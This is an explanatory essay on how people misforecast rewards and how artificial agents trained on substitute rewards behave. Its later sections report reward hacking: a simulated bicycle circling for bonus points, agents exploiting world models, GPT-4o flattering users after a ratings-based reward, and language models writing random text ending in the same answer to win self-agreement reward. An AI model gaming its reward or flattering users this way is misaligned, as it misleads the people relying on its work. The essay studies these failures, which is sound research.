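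A change that large is possible because the group had only seven studies, and because an analyst has to classify an event as good or bad before deciding whether people overestimated its effect. When shoppers predict more pleasure than they feel after paying a certain price, they have overestimated its effect if the price was good news and underestimated it if the price was bad news. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) defended their coding in their reply, *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*. They pointed out that, even with the disputed conditions removed, the bias was still much larger for general feelings after a delay than for the other combinations.

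They also reran the playpen experiment with larger groups, because the two sides disagreed about whether a couple of minutes counts as a delay. Forecasters predicted how bad the story would make them feel on a nine-point scale, and their average was 4.92. People who rated their feelings straight after reading it averaged 4.33. The average was 3.41 for those who first answered two questions about how well written and absorbing the story was, and 2.93 for those who first watched a neutral two-minute video.

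Levine and colleagues take this as evidence that people can predict their immediate reaction, since the gap between 4.92 and 4.33 was not significant, though it was in the direction of an overestimate. People made a larger error in predicting how soon the feeling would fade, which is close to what Gilbert and colleagues had originally claimed. They had called it a "durability bias" and allowed that people might be fairly good at predicting a feeling's intensity. A summary of a research grant to Lench and Levine, reposted on Grantome, also describes preliminary findings that people overestimate how often and how long they will feel an emotion but predict its intensity far more accurately.

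The two sides therefore disagree less about the facts than their titles suggest. People overestimate how much an event will change their general happiness later, though the usual question makes this error look bigger than it is. It is less certain that they also overestimate how strongly they will feel while thinking about the event, and any such error is probably smaller. A lottery player may be roughly right about how he will feel when he checks his numbers and finds he has won, but he is more likely to misjudge how happy he will be on an ordinary day three years later.

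### Lottery winners

The claim that winning a lottery doesn't make people happier usually comes from a 1978 study by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They interviewed 22 people who had won between $50,000 and $1 million in the Illinois State Lottery, 22 non-winners from the same areas, and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00, the comparison group at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96. The winners reported less pleasure than the comparison group from everyday things such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend.

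The lottery winners were a full point happier than the paraplegics, although people sometimes retell the study as finding no difference. The study did not find a significant difference between the winners and their neighbours. But with 22 people in each group, it had a good chance of detecting only a very large difference, of about 0.9 standard deviations, so it could have missed a worthwhile improvement. The researchers also did not measure happiness before the wins, so the groups may have differed from the start.

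Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini avoided both problems in a study published in 2020. They surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw, and compared winners of large prizes with players who had the same chance of winning them. The groups differed only by luck, so any difference in their answers was probably due to the prize. Large prizes increased satisfaction with life as a whole, and the increase lasted for more than a decade with no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller.

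The evidence from Swedish lottery winners is much stronger than Brickman's, and it rules out the claim that winning makes no lasting difference. It also suggests that the forecast "If I win the lottery, I'll live happily ever after" is exaggerated but partly true, although Gilbert and colleagues had used it as an example of one that was undoubtedly wrong.

The difference between life satisfaction and happiness may have something in common with the dispute about forecasts. People who judge their life as a whole probably think about their finances, and the Swedish team found that satisfaction with money accounted for much of the improvement. People who report how happy they feel may be thinking about their children or a bad night's sleep. A prize could therefore improve life satisfaction for decades and have less effect on happiness.

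Neither study shows whether winning disappoints people, because neither team asked the winners beforehand how they expected to feel. The Swedish winners could have been more satisfied than other players but much less satisfied than they had expected to be.

### Does a wrong forecast keep people working?

Forecasting errors show that the reward people expect can differ from the reward they get, but not that the expectation sustained anyone's effort. Gilbert and colleagues did not measure how hard people worked or why. An assistant professor may work for years because she overrates how happy tenure will make her, but she may also work because she enjoys research, needs the salary or wants her colleagues' respect.

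The researchers considered one way forecasts might have affected effort, as a possible flaw in their design. Professors who most dreaded missing tenure might have worked hardest and so got it, leaving mainly people who cared less among those who missed it. In that case, predicted misery at missing tenure would have kept people working.

Expected feelings may well influence effort. Levine and colleagues cite research showing that people invest more in an outcome when they expect it to affect them more strongly. But an accurate forecast could motivate someone as well as an inflated one. In Oettingen's research, job seekers who daydreamed about success sent fewer applications, which suggests that imagining a good future can go with less effort. A questionnaire rating may also differ from the learned value that steers behaviour, since people and animals can want things without expecting to enjoy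 them. To find out whether an overestimate keeps people working, an experimenter would have to correct their forecasts without changing the prize and see whether they gave up sooner.

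## Why does disappointment often fail to end the pursuit?

People often keep pursuing a reward after repeated disappointment, even though a learner that corrects its errors should lose interest. One reason is that extinction is slow after intermittent reward. People may also learn less from losses than from wins, misremember earlier disappointments, or explain a failure in a way that makes another attempt seem worthwhile. They may also find the pursuit itself rewarding, whatever the outcome.

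### Learning more from wins than from losses

The temporal-difference rule normally uses one learning rate for every surprise. Suppose instead that a learner has a rate α₊ for good surprises and a rate α₋ for bad ones. A cue brings a reward worth 1 with probability p, and otherwise brings nothing. Each win raises the cue's value V by α₊(1 − V), and each miss lowers it by α₋V. The value settles where the average gain equals the average loss:

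pα₊(1 − V) = (1 − p)α₋V

V = pα₊ / (pα₊ + (1 − p)α₋)

If the two rates are equal, they cancel and V is simply p. But if the reward comes on 5% of trials, and the rates are 0.2 for good surprises and 0.02 for bad ones, then

V = 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.019) ≈ 0.34

This learner values the cue at nearly seven times its average reward. The bias doesn't inflate the value of a guaranteed reward, which soon stops producing surprises. So the learner would give up a guaranteed reward of 0.3 for a gamble that averages 0.05.

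The bias could keep someone playing a lottery for the small prizes alone. Suppose one ticket in 20 pays $10. A learner with equal rates for good and bad surprises would value the ticket at 50 cents, but the biased learner would value it at about $3.45, which is more than a $2 ticket costs. The jackpot adds nothing to this value for a player who has never won it, because it has never given them a good surprise to learn from. If the prizes stopped altogether, the ticket's value would eventually fall to zero. With a rate of 0.02 for bad surprises, it would take 114 losses to fall by 90%, or a little over two years at one draw a week.

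To compare how fast people learn from better-than-expected and worse-than-expected results, researchers fit a model with a separate learning rate for each to people's choices. Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning*, found that people in a simple trial-and-error task learned faster from better-than-expected results. *Biased belief updating and suboptimal choice in foraging decisions* lists similar findings for people's beliefs about their financial prospects, intelligence and looks. It also reports the bias in a foraging task, where too much optimism can lead people to turn down decent offers while they wait for better ones.

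### Is the asymmetry real?

People tend to repeat a losing choice if they ignore losses or if they repeat choices out of habit. *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* explains that these causes are hard to tell apart because learning more from wins than from losses itself leads to repetition. *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (2024) therefore models them separately. In its simulations, feedback changes an option's value, while choosing an option can make it more likely to be chosen again.

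A sensible learner can also look biased. Someone who has seen 100 draws should hardly change their estimate after one more, so their learning rate should fall with experience. *Bias or Optimality* (2025) shows mathematically that a falling learning rate reduces switching between options, as a biased learning rate does.

A person who begins with high hopes will also take longer to give up, even if they learn equally from good and bad news. *Children are full of optimism, but those rose-tinted glasses are fading* accounted for this by estimating each participant's starting belief separately, and still attributed children's greater optimism to weaker learning from bad outcomes.

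*The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry* reports that researchers also disagree about the direction of the bias. *Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 2001) argued that bad events have more impact than good ones in almost every area of life, including learning. Its examples include trauma and harsh feedback, which do harm, whereas a losing ticket only fails to bring a reward, so the findings could both be right.

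People probably also differ in how much they learn from disappointment. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* describes a 2012 study by Niv and colleagues in which people who learned more from bad surprises avoided risk, while those who learned more from good surprises sought it. If people do differ in this way, those who still buy lottery tickets after 20 years may be the ones who learn least from losing.

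The bias may be real but too small to explain much. In *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, people learned from feedback that was 50%, 75% or 100% credible. Good feedback had roughly twice the effect of bad feedback, whereas the paper's models of ideal reasoning predicted that bad feedback would have the larger effect. If we treat this as a two-to-one ratio of learning rates, a reward on 5% of trials gives a value of about 0.10, not 0.34, and the ticket with the $10 prizes is worth about 95 cents. The bias was also smallest when the feedback was fully credible, as lottery results are.

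Giving more weight to good outcomes than to bad ones can even be useful. In simulations in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Learning and Choice Under Uncertainty*, learners with this bias earned more, especially when the better of two options gave a reward only 40% of the time and the other 10%. A learner who gives every loss full weight may abandon the better option after a short unlucky run.

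Unequal learning magnifies the effect of actual rewards. Without them, learned value still falls to zero, as expected if actual rewards are needed to maintain it. Unequal learning therefore does not support the idea that imagination is a reward.

### Misremembering the disappointment

People can also fail to learn from a reward that arrives but disappoints them. In an earlier review, Wilson and Gilbert described a 2001 experiment they ran with Jay Meyers in which people were told they had done well on a test of social aptitude. The news made them less happy than they had expected. Fifteen minutes later, they predicted how they would feel after doing well on similar tests, including another version of the one they had just taken. Their predictions were as high as those of people who had received no such news.

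Fifteen minutes is too short for people to have forgotten how they felt, so Wilson and Gilbert suggest that people never thought back to the feeling. Other research fits this explanation, since people's forecasts were not very accurate unless something prompted them to think about similar past events.

After a longer time, memory becomes unreliable. Before the 2000 presidential election was settled, Wilson, Meyers and Gilbert asked Republicans how they would feel if George W. Bush won. After he won, they were less happy than they had predicted. Four months later, they remembered being happier than they had been, though not as happy as they had predicted. Another experiment with the social aptitude test and three studies of holidays found the same pattern. The impact bias therefore also affects memory, though less strongly, and people forget part of their disappointment.

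People misremember their predictions too. Three days before the 2005 Super Bowl, Meyvis, Ratner and Levav (2010), in *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings*, asked students to predict their general happiness, on a seven-point scale, five days after the game if their team lost. The 19 supporters of the losing team who cared about the game had predicted 3.95 on average, but reported 4.89. They then recalled having predicted 4.47, which made their error seem to be 0.42 points when it was actually 0.94. Correcting their next forecast by the error they remembered would therefore change it by less than half as much as it should.

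Nineteen people is a small group, but the same thing happened with 73 supporters of John McCain after he lost the 2008 election. The best evidence that faulty memory prevents learning comes from the last of the team's five studies, which used sweets. Reminding participants of their actual forecasts led them to adjust their next forecasts more.

People can also dismiss a bad result without learning how well they cope with failure, which leaves their expectations unchanged. In a second study by Wilson, Meyers and Gilbert, people who did badly on the social aptitude test decided that it was unfair and trivial. A few weeks later they correctly remembered that the result had not upset them much, but thought they would have predicted this. In the related 2001 experiment, people who had done badly still expected to be as upset by failing other tests as the other participants expected to be.

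These studies measured forecasts, which may differ from the learned value that guides behaviour. Someone could keep saying that holidays are wonderful while feeling less and less inclined to book one. But if plans depend on conscious forecasts, an overly positive memory could keep a goal attractive. Because people partly reconstruct how they felt, imagination would then help to preserve the expectation, even if imagining were not itself rewarding. The holidaymakers did, however, enjoy their holidays.

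People may learn from experience to expect events to affect them for less time, but if so, the learning takes decades. Wilson, Gilbert and Timothy Salthouse asked people aged 20 to 91 how long the effects of various events would last, including the death of a relative and winning a million dollars. Among those over 60, older people predicted shorter effects.

### Trying again after failing

Dieters often fail, work out what went wrong, and start another diet. Polivy and Herman (2002), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, call this cycle the "false hope syndrome". They attribute it to unrealistic expectations about how fast, how much and how easily people can change, and about what the change will do for them. Someone who expects to lose ten kilos in a month, and to find love as a result, will probably fail by that standard even if the diet works reasonably well. But if they conclude that they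 chose the wrong diet, they have a reason to try another.

*The False-Hope Syndrome* adds that starting an attempt makes people feel optimistic and in control, and that these feelings override what they learned from earlier failures. The feelings resemble an imagined reward because they come before anything has changed. If deciding to diet feels good each time, people could come to repeat the decision for that feeling, even if every diet fails.

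*Effects of resolving to change one's own behavior* tested part of the theory in 2009 by randomly assigning people to exercise more, to meditate, or to make no change. Random assignment matters because people who choose to start exercising may already be more optimistic. The first two predictions were that committing to a change would raise people's expectations and that they would then fall short of them. The results for exercise agreed with both. But the experiment covered only one attempt, so it can't show that inflated hopes make people try again after several failures.

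Trying again may also be reasonable. The book *Psychological Self-Help* says that most self-improvements take five or six tries on average. If every attempt had a one-in-six chance of success, 58% of people would fail three times in a row, and those who then gave up would usually be making a mistake. *"False" hope* (2002), a review of research on hope, concluded that the available evidence did not support psychologists' criticisms of false hope.

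Dieters may feel optimistic at the start for reasons other than imagining a thinner self. Friends may praise the decision, and the first week may bring some real weight loss. Researchers could test the role of praise by asking some dieters to keep their plans secret. If starting felt just as good to them, praise would be an unlikely explanation.

Explaining a failure can also help people to give up. In another experiment in Wilson and Gilbert's review, students competed for a hypothetical date. The losers rated the date less favourably than the winners did, and those who lowered their opinion most were in the best mood. Someone who decides that the prize was not worth having has no reason to continue, unlike a dieter who blames the diet and looks for a new one.

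### The flood that never came

The most famous example of people explaining away a failure is the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. She predicted that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue them first. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, who had joined the group posing as believers, reports that when neither arrived, Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, her followers had previously shown little interest in recruiting but now eagerly sought publicity. Festinger took this as evidence for cognitive dissonance, his theory that people try to reduce conflict between their beliefs and the facts.

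If this account were right, disappointment could strengthen a belief, which no simple learning rule would predict. *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) argues from newly unsealed papers that the account is wrong and that the psychologists knew this. According to Kelly, the group had been recruiting for months. In early December, Martin and another member spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots. On 18 December, Martin lectured an Air Force sergeant for an hour and a half. *When Prophecy Fails* describes the first visit as part of a period of little recruiting, but the second as a good example of the group's efforts to win converts.

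The psychologists also influenced what they were studying. Martin regarded Riecken as spiritually important and called him "Brother Henry". On the night the prophecy failed, Riecken mocked her first attempt to explain the failure and walked out. Charles Laughead, a doctor who had lost his job for promoting the prophecy, followed him outside and told him to keep the faith. Riecken then went back in and said his doubts were gone. Martin cheered up and began writing the message about the cancelled flood.

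Kelly reports that Martin later recanted, and that the group soon broke up and abandoned the prophecy. A Baha'i group also lost members and enthusiasm after failed predictions, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that such failures harmed their recruiting. Kelly adds that scholars have overestimated how often such groups survive, because a group that collapses is harder to find and study.

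His evidence seriously weakens the claim that failure made Martin's followers more committed. Still, they didn't give up at once. They waited through several missed rescues, and Laughead defended the prophecy that same night. He told Riecken that he had given up nearly everything and couldn't afford to doubt. Quitting would have meant accepting that he had lost his career for nothing, while staying at least brought the approval of the remaining believers. These motives could have kept him going for a while even if imagining spaceships gave him no reward, though the approval would have ended when the group broke up.

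### Getting paid along the way

According to Byrnes, people carry out long projects because approval rewards each step. This implies that they will rarely take a first step that nobody admires. As evidence, he cites reactions to someone who takes a highly paid job to give the money to charity. He expects most people to assume that this person is lying or very strange, since the job itself doesn't look charitable. In a community that admires the plan, however, the same person could feel proud from the first day. Byrnes adds that people don't have to think about approval each time, since the work itself can come to feel good.

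If he is right, people can fail to reach a distant goal for years without being disappointed, because approval sustains the pursuit. Approval is a primary reward if people are born wanting it.

Someone discussing this with Byrnes objected that approval might explain why he works on long-term problems but not which plan he chooses, since he compares plans by their likely results. Byrnes replied that reasoning predicts what each plan will do, but the critic still has to make one result more attractive than another. This answers the objection, but his main evidence is everyday observation. A better test would vary approval and the chance of success separately. If Byrnes is right, people should keep going while their friends admire them, even if the odds get worse, and lose interest when the admiration stops, even if the odds improve.

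People could also keep going because they enjoy the prospect of a reward. Wilson and Gilbert describe an experiment in which students won a draw for a prize such as a camera or a CD player. Some learned straight away which of their two favourite prizes they would get, and others waited until a second session about two hours later. Both groups were happy at first. By the end of the second session, the students who had known all along were less happy than before, while those who had waited were slightly happier. Not knowing which prize they would get seems to have prolonged the pleasure, though these students knew they would get something good.

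Ainslie argues that distant goals must be rewarding now, and he applies this to heaven and retirement. People sometimes say they behave well to get to heaven, but they have no experience of it that could correct their picture. A young worker's picture of retirement is similarly untested. Ainslie thinks that people try out such scenes in imagination and keep the ones that feel rewarding, much as a rat pausing in a maze seems to try out each path in its brain before choosing.

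Unlike Martin's predicted flood, heaven has no date on which a living believer could be disappointed. Under the temporal-difference rule, an agent that expects no reward until a distant day has no prediction error before then, so its hope can last without daydreams to sustain it. But the rule doesn't explain where the hope came from or solve Ainslie's puzzle about discounting.

Retirement is a weaker example than Ainslie suggests, since young workers can watch their parents retire. Believers in heaven can't learn from other people's experience, but many belong to congregations that approve of good behaviour now, and belief may also relieve their fear of death. Researchers could separate these rewards from the pleasure of imagining heaven by following believers who move away from their congregations. If those who picture heaven vividly kept up their religious habits longer than equally convinced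 believers who rarely picture it, that would support Ainslie's account.

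## What happens when artificial agents are trained on learned or imagined reward?

An artificial agent that gets a reward only at the end of a long task may never reach the end by chance, and then it has nothing to learn from. Engineers therefore often add a reward that arrives sooner, or use a substitute for the one they care about. They can tell when a substitute stops producing useful behaviour by measuring whether the agent still does the original task, which is much harder to do with a miser or a lottery player.

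### A bonus for getting closer

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. The goal was 1,000 metres away, and an untrained program that kept falling over would hardly ever reach it by luck, so they gave the program a bonus for riding towards it. In their first attempts they did not penalise riding away, and the bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

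Suppose the bonus is one point for each metre gained and the circle has a radius of 30 metres. On each lap, the bicycle earns 60 points as it moves 60 metres towards the goal and loses none as it moves away again. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points, once. After 17 laps, the circling bicycle has 1,020 points and can keep earning more. The program had learned well, because the bonus made circling a better policy than riding to the goal.

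Engineers call such bonuses reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add one without changing which policy is best. The bonus for moving from situation s to situation s′ has to take the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ (phi), the potential, is a number that the designer gives to each situation, such as minus the distance to the goal. As before, γ is the discount on later reward. Take three places, A, B and C, with potentials of 1, 2 and 3, and let γ be 1. The bonuses for one lap are then

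- A to B: 2 − 1 = 1
- B to C: 3 − 2 = 1
- C to A: 1 − 3 = −2

These add up to zero, so circling earns nothing. The bicycle would likewise lose 60 points on the far half of each lap.

The bonuses need not cancel exactly when γ is less than 1, but they still can't favour one policy over another. If we discount each bonus and add them up over T steps, every potential in between appears twice with opposite signs, which leaves

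total bonus = γᵀΦ(last) − Φ(first)

Over a long enough run the first term shrinks to zero, and every policy gets the same total bonus, −Φ(first), so the bonus can't change the policies' ranking. Ng and colleagues also proved that a bonus of any other form can make a worse policy rank highest, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with such a bonus learns exactly as it would without the bonus if the potential were added to its initial value estimates. A safe bonus is therefore a first guess about value, which experience can correct. Byrnes's suggestion that reward follows changes in expectation has the same form, with the strength of the expectation as the potential, which is why his daydreamer's rewards added up to zero.

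### Curiosity and noise

A designer who doesn't know what progress looks like can't choose a useful potential, but can reward the agent for finding things out. In one common method, the agent predicts what it will see next and receives a bonus equal to the squared error of its prediction. In a new corridor, the error is large at first. Once the agent has learned what the corridor looks like, the bonus disappears and the agent moves on.

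Training agents on learned or imagined reward can work surprisingly well. Yuri Burda and colleagues reported in 2018 that agents trained only on a curiosity bonus, without access to the score, did well in many video games. Players who succeed in a game tend to reach new scenes, while those who die return to an opening they have already seen.

The bonus fails when something remains unpredictable. If a screen shows 0 or 1 at random, the best prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the bonus stays at 0.25 however long the agent watches. The corridor's bonus eventually falls below that, and the agent then earns more by watching the screen. Burda's team put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel at random, and the agent took far longer to learn to reach the exit.

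In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in prediction, which avoids this trap. The error for the random screen stays at 0.25, so the improvement is zero. But improvement is difficult to measure in practice, because an agent's predictions get better and worse for many reasons.

Curiosity doesn't need food or a score to sustain it, but it can still be a primary reward if a process outside the agent built it in. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) quotes a similar argument by Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto. They argue that the reward in a learning program corresponds to an animal's primary rewards, which evolution built in because they helped the animal's ancestors reproduce.

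In 2009 Singh, Lewis and Barto simulated the selection of reward functions. Their agents lived in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and could eat only when they weren't thirsty. The researchers measured an agent's success only by how much of its life it spent without hunger. They tried many reward functions and kept the one whose agents succeeded most. That function gave hungry agents less reward when they were also thirsty, although thirst didn't count towards success.

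This is compatible with Ng's theorem, which warns against bonuses that change the best policy, because an agent with a short life may never find the best policy, and a reward for drinking helps it find a good one in time. The simulation therefore supports a broad view of primary reward, in which anything that tended to help can be built in. Such a reward function is corrected by the success or failure of whole lives, so an agent that meets a new kind of noisy screen could watch it until it died without its reward function changing.

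### Learning inside a world model

An agent can also learn from simulated experience, produced by a world model, in place of real experience. Hamrick (2019), in *Analogues of mental simulation and imagination in deep learning*, describes the most popular method for this, Dyna, and compares it with people who imagine throwing a ball and later throw it better.

The danger is that the agent gets good at the wrong world. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent in 2018 to dodge fireballs in a world model of a video game, then tested it in the game itself. The score was the number of time steps it survived. They could also adjust how random the world model was:

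| World model | Score in imagination | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no randomness | 2,086 | 193 |
| More randomness | 918 | 1,092 |

Moving at random in the real game scored 210, so the agent that did best in imagination had learned nothing useful. With so little randomness in the imagined game, the monsters didn't shoot, so the agent had nothing to dodge. Adding randomness made the imagined game harder and less exploitable. *On the utility of dreaming* (Windridge, Svensson and Thill, 2020) analyses this system and warns that false imagined data can easily come to dominate an agent's training data.

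Taher Jafferjee and colleagues identified a more specific problem in *Hallucinating Value* (2020). An imperfect world model sometimes predicts a situation that can't occur, such as standing inside a wall. The agent still has a value estimate for it, because a learning program gives some value to any input. The temporal-difference rule then uses that value to update a real situation:

V(real) ← V(real) + α[r + γV(imagined) − V(real)]

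Suppose the real situation is worth 1, the estimate for standing in the wall is 5, the reward r is zero and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Each imagined step into the wall pulls the estimate for the real situation towards 4.5. The agent would normally correct an error of this size by going to the overrated place and getting less reward than it predicted. But it can never stand inside the wall, so experience never corrects that estimate.

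Jafferjee's team compared four versions of Dyna. Three updated the values of real situations towards those of imagined ones. The fourth, safer version imagined situations that might have come before a real one, and updated their values from the real one's. An impossible situation might then get a wrong value, but the agent would seldom use it. The results supported the team's hypothesis that values from impossible situations were misleading the agents.

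A lottery player's picture of life after the jackpot is in some ways like the place inside the wall. He could reach that life, but the chance is so small that the value he gives it may never be corrected.

The most successful line of agents trained this way is Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019. The third version, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, repeats three steps:

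- It acts in the real environment and records what happens, including any reward.
- It trains a world model on the recordings to predict what comes next and how much reward comes with it.
- It starts from recorded situations, imagines about 15 steps ahead, and trains its actor and critic on the imagined results.

This version did well on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It was the first program to collect a diamond in *Minecraft* without learning from human players, though it received rewards for milestones such as making a wooden pickaxe. It imagined only short sequences, starting from real situations, and each new policy produced new recordings that exposed the world model's mistakes and kept correcting it.

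Dreamer 4, released in September 2025, learned to get diamonds in Minecraft without acting in the game during training. Its world model learned from roughly 2,500 hours of recorded human play, and the agent then practised only in imagined play generated by that model. In test games, it got a diamond 0.7% of the time and an iron pickaxe, a necessary step, 29% of the time. A penalty discouraged it from straying far from what the human players did, and so from situations where the world model had little data. Imagined reward can evidently teach a long and difficult skill without new real reward, but here both the world model and the limits on the agent's behaviour came from real experience.

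### Reward models trained on human preferences

A program can calculate the true reward in a game, but not whether an answer is helpful, so developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often use a reward model. In the procedure Lambert and colleagues describe, people compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher.

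An early experiment showed why a reward model needs fresh human comparisons during training. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play video games using people's comparisons of short clips. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. Comparing clips of its later play would have let people penalise this behaviour.

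Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the problem in 2022. Asking people to score millions of answers would have cost too much, so they treated one large reward model as the true judge and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised answers against the imitations. The imitation's score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. When they generated n answers and picked the one with the highest imitation score, the true score approximately followed

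true score = d × (a − b × d)

where d is a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and a and b depend on the reward model. If a is 1 and b is 0.1, the true score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and is back to zero when d is 10. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula. Larger reward models, and ones trained on more comparisons, could withstand more optimisation.

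In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with whatever they said. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought that the update's combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Users probably liked the individual answers they rated highly, but the ratings measured only part of what they wanted.

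Earlier that year the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained the reasoning of its R1 model using rules that checked final answers and ran code. It avoided learned reward models partly because a model can exploit them during long training, and retraining them takes extra resources. Many developers have since used such checks for mathematics and programming, but they still need learned models to judge advice, style and much else.

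In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) measured how far a reward model misdirects training in mathematics, where the right answers are known. They compared the direction in which each reward would change a language model with the direction given by correct answers. On their scale, 1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite. An off-the-shelf reward model scored 0.982, but its error was in the same direction across problems, so adding more problems wouldn't remove it. A reward for longer answers scored −0.415.

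These figures are from the first step of training, and the model being trained could exploit the small error much further in later steps. Mathematics may also be an easy case, since a reward model has more room for error when it judges an essay.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

The substitute furthest from the true reward is one the model produces entirely by itself. Suppose a language model answers a mathematics problem 32 times, and 18 of the answers are 7. Those 18 each get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. Nobody checks whether 7 is right. The method has some chance of working because a model's most common answer is right more often than a typical single answer.

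Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tried this with a model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it separately on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems it hadn't seen. With each set, its peak accuracy was about double that of the original model. With two of the sets, it did about as well as a model rewarded for correct answers.

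On DAPO, the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. Each step used 16 of the set's 17,398 problems, so the model had seen between 37% and 55% of them at the peak. As accuracy fell, the model's reward for agreement suddenly rose. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two sample answers from another model after 846 steps of the same kind of training on science questions. One is about the amount of sucrose in a solution, and the other is about the top speed of a wheel. In both, the model works out the correct result, 68.4 grams in the first, and then gives 0 as its final answer. It gets full reward both times because all its other attempts also end in 0.

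He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain why agreement tends to feed on itself. If p is the probability of the majority answer, the best response to one round of this reward raises it to

new p = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of a penalty for changing the model. Take β as 1 and start with p at 0.40. Successive rounds raise it to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93. Real training moves only part of the way each time, but in the same direction. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result, that this reward drives a model towards its most likely answer even when that answer is wrong.

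He and colleagues also trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, training just made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred. Only three answers changed between right and wrong.

### Why the method works at first

Models get better at problems they haven't practised, which is puzzling if training only strengthens existing answers. Wilson and colleagues attribute this to each training update combining hundreds of problems. A single problem contributes less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, so a wrong majority answer has little effect unless many wrong majority answers change the model in the same direction.

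They tested this by deliberately corrupting correct rewards. Reversing about 20% of them at random left the direction of training unchanged, with a score of 1.01, where 1 means no change and the small excess is measurement error. When they reversed the same share by taking rewards from the longest correct answers and giving them to the shortest wrong ones, the score fell to 0.29. Reversing 31% this way pushed the model away from correct answers. The majority vote scored 0.997, so its mistakes affected training like random ones.

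After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the model had a correct majority on 13 of 66 hard problems that it had previously got wrong and had not trained on. This is good evidence that agreement can teach something beyond the answers it rewards. But the share of all 500 test problems with a correct majority rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% for a model trained on correct answers. The runs were too short to include a collapse. The explanation fits the early gains well, but the mistakes may later start to push in the same direction, for example if the model learns that 0 is always a safe answer.

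A model can train on its own text without harm if nothing in the process favours confident answers. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) describes a model that learned repeatedly from its own answers to 3,000 questions. Its uncertainty stayed level for five rounds when it trained in a single pass on a faithful sample of those answers. Choosing the training answers by the model's own confidence made it more overconfident, though this result comes from a single run.

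Rewarding a model for confidence can fail in different ways, depending on the formula. When He and colleagues compared five self-generated rewards on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, performance rose and then fell under all of them. One reward was the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its words. Ten words with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, but a hundred give 0.00003, so the model learned to write very short answers. Two others rewarded low average uncertainty per word, and the model learned to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. The other two, majority vote and a measure of self-certainty, failed more gradually.

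### What delays the collapse

He et al., who observed these collapses, also tried to prevent them. They adjusted the training settings for each reward, then combined the most stable settings for the majority vote. The model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

Training on fewer problems worked better. With 32 or 128 problems the model stayed stable for all 600 steps, while with 512 or more it learned to exploit the reward. The small sets seem to have let the model settle on an answer to each problem without changing its general behaviour. Training on 32 problems produced some improvement on other problems even when nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. However, the model soon gives the same answer every time to each problem in a small set, and then it can learn nothing more from that set.

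Training on easier problems also helped. When Shafayat and colleagues used only the easiest third of DAPO, the model didn't collapse in three passes and was nearly as accurate as one trained in the ordinary way on the whole set. They could pick these problems without knowing the answers by choosing the ones the original model answered most consistently.

Another approach is to keep the labels fixed. Shafayat's team had the original model vote once on every problem and used those answers as the targets throughout. Training became much more stable and the results were about as good. Wilson and colleagues disagree about the value of this, because in their tests fixed labels were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but moved the model much less in the direction that correct answers would. Both could be right, since Shafayat's team measured accuracy over a long run and Wilson's measured the direction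 of individual updates. Training on fixed labels may improve a model more slowly but also harm it less.

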